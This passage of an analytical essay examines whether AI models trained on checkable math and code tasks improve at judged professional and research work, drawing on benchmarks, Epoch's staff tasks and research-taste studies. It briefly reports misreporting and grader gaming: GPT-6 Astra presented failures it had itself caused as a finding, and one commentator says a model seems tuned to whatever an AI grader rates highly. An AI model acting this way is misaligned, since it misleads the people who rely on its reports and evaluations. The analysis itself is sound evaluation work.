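| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

In one case, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A few lines of code can measure a video's length or test whether a file opens. Training on checkable tasks could therefore teach an agent to deliver complete, working files, which would raise its RLI score even if its taste stayed the same.

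Better vision could also raise the score. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially on projects they had to inspect visually, such as buildings and games. Scale AI reports that in a separate test, 70 to 80 percent of failures by agents working with images came from perception rather than reasoning.

Agents' few successes in 2025 included logos, sound effects, written reports and interactive charts. No simple program can check whether a logo is good, yet agents could sometimes do such work before they were strong at most other projects. But models learn to make images and text largely from human examples, so these successes may not have come from training on mathematics and code.

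RLI's task descriptions are also unusually complete. The professionals who had done the work supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers left out projects that required talking to a client. The index therefore mostly tests work that is well described but hard to measure. Fable 5.2 would probably satisfy fewer clients if they gave it only a vague paragraph.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time in 2025, but this may overstate their consistency because almost every project failed. Two judges who each rejected a random 97 percent of projects would also agree about 94 percent of the time. When evaluators compared two agents' work, they agreed 56.9 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and seldom preferred opposite agents, so they could evidently see real differences. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on whether projects succeed to fall as agents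 improve.

### Do coding scores predict the results?

If skill carries over from code, models that are better at coding should also do better on judged work. Anthropic's product page allows a rough comparison because it includes two coding benchmarks, RLI, and a test of office work called AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase is scored both by the share of a rubric that the model's work meets and by an Elo rating, a chess-style score based on comparisons between pairs of models.

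| Model | FrontierCode | FrontierSWE | RLI | Briefcase rubric | Briefcase Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 41.3% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% | 20.8% | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% | – | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 17.9% | 61.5% | 1669 |

The four models with an RLI score rank in the same order on FrontierCode, as we would expect if skill carried over, but the gaps between them differ in size. GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 by 10.4 points on FrontierCode but by 2.9 on RLI. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points on FrontierCode, yet its RLI score is nearly twice that of Opus 5.5. Something other than coding skill must account for much of that difference in RLI scores.

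The order partly reverses on AA-Briefcase. GPT-6 Astra is better than Fable 5.1 on both coding benchmarks but worse on both measures of office work, so a buyer can't choose a model for office work by looking at its coding scores. Coding skill may still carry over, because the two models come from different companies, which may have trained them on very different office tasks.

The two AA-Briefcase scores also differ from each other. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon meet almost the same share of the rubric, but their Elo ratings range from 1611 to 1800. The 189-point gap means Opus 5.5 should win about 75 percent of its comparisons with Gemini 4 Carbon. Either the rubric misses qualities that matter in the comparisons, as Mazeika and colleagues found with their own rubrics, or the comparisons favour something that shouldn't matter, such as a polished style.

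### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee.

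The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Its code had run, but a competent researcher would have noticed that the setup caused the failures.

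One would expect this pattern if training on checkable tasks carried over only partly. But clearly defined tasks may also be easier because they leave fewer decisions to the model.

Epoch tested newer models in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have such models judge themselves in training.

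The study's headline makes AI look worse than the results do, for two reasons. A score of 82 percent counts as a failure, because the standard requires everything to be right. The group also drops tasks once models can do them. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

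An all-or-nothing standard can also make steady progress look sudden. If a project has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1 percent of the time. If that chance rises to 82 percent, it will meet all ten about 14 percent of the time. A moderate improvement in many small skills could therefore cause a large jump in a measure like RLI, which counts only projects that a client would accept, even if the model has not suddenly acquired taste.

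The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar imbalance in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says can solve extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed with Fable 5.2. He gave it an open-ended request for something striking to share with his readers and saw creativity and judgement in the video it made. He says that important gaps remain, but that they no longer come from simple errors and are harder to describe. Both are individual impressions, but they fit Epoch's finding that two models with similar benchmark results can differ greatly in ordinary work.

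### Judging and proposing research

Research is a demanding test of carry-over because the value of an idea may not become clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

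Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

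Almost all the models in the test scored close enough to 50 percent that they could have been guessing. The test therefore provides little evidence that models that do well on agent benchmarks are also good at judging research.

The test is too small to settle much more than that. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent most of the time, so even Fable 5's result could be luck. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, the experts agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, which makes the skill hard to measure in anyone.

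How the models compared the proposals may also explain part of the difficulty. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. The models may have learned more about good research than their overall scores indicate.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models can come up with good ideas. Six models received research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The researchers compared the proposals with papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The models chose tasks and methods similar to those in the papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

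A proposal that poorly matches published papers could still be a good idea that nobody else pursued, so the researchers asked experts to compare AI proposals with real papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success, and those unlike any human paper did worst. Models had learned the form of a proposal better than they had learned to choose a plan that would work. The papers had an advantage, because their plans had presumably already worked well enough to publish.

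### Why higher scores can't show where the skill came from

Several things could explain Fable 5.2's RLI score. Anthropic might have trained the model mainly on mathematics and code, and the skill carried over. It might have trained the model on thousands of design and editing jobs scored by people or judge models. Or the model might interpret images more accurately, or have learned from more examples of professional work. Any of these would raise the score, and Anthropic's published descriptions of its training don't show how much each contributed.

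Direct training on similar work would be cheap for a large developer. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for an existing project, and at that price 10,000 projects would cost $410,000. The researchers keep 230 of their 240 projects private, which stops developers from training on the test itself, but developers could still buy other logos, floor plans and games. Hong and colleagues compare training aimed at a benchmark to teaching a student for the SAT, the American university entrance exam.

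If direct training explains most of the increase, progress will depend on whether developers can collect examples and reliable judgements for each new type of work. If carry-over explains it, training on automatically checked tasks will keep improving models even at work for which nobody has collected examples. The two explanations predict different results on tasks unlike the model's training tasks, but outsiders can't use a test like RLI to decide between them because they don't know which tasks those are.

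A controlled experiment could. Researchers would start with one model and make three copies:

1. The first gets no further training.
2. The second trains only on mathematics and code, with automatic checks as the reward.
3. The third trains for the same amount of computing time on design, writing and similar projects, with people judging its work.

All three copies would then attempt new projects of the kind the third copy trained on, and people who didn't know which copy had done the work would judge the results. Suppose the copies succeed on 10, 16 and 30 percent of projects. Training on checkable tasks would have raised success by 6 percentage points and direct training by 20, so carry-over would provide 30 percent of the benefit of direct training.

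The researchers would also need to record why attempts failed. If the second copy delivered fewer corrupted files but its designs looked no better, it would have learned to finish jobs without learning what makes the work good. They could do the same for software by asking maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests. If the second copy's patches passed more tests but maintainers accepted no more of them, the extra skill would not have carried over to what maintainers look for.

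Such an experiment would be feasible but would take substantial evaluation time. At RLI's average of 11.4 minutes per judgement and three judgements per project, evaluating 240 projects takes about 137 hours for each copy. Even then, the 6-point gain in the example would have a margin of error of about 6 points if each copy attempted a separate set of projects. Giving all three copies the same projects would reduce that margin by removing differences in project difficulty.

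The QUBRIC study used a similar design on a smaller scale. It found gains on requests that nobody had rewritten, which is some evidence that skill can carry over from well-defined tasks to looser ones. However, language models marked the training answers, so the study didn't test what happens when the only reward is an automatic check.

Leading laboratories could run a simpler test with models they already have. Many train models in stages, so a developer could have people judge a model's work on described tasks just before and just after the stage that uses verifiable rewards. The comparison would be fair only if every task in that stage were checkable. A result from a small open model might not hold for larger ones, since a model that has already learned more about what makes work good may gain more from better problem-solving.
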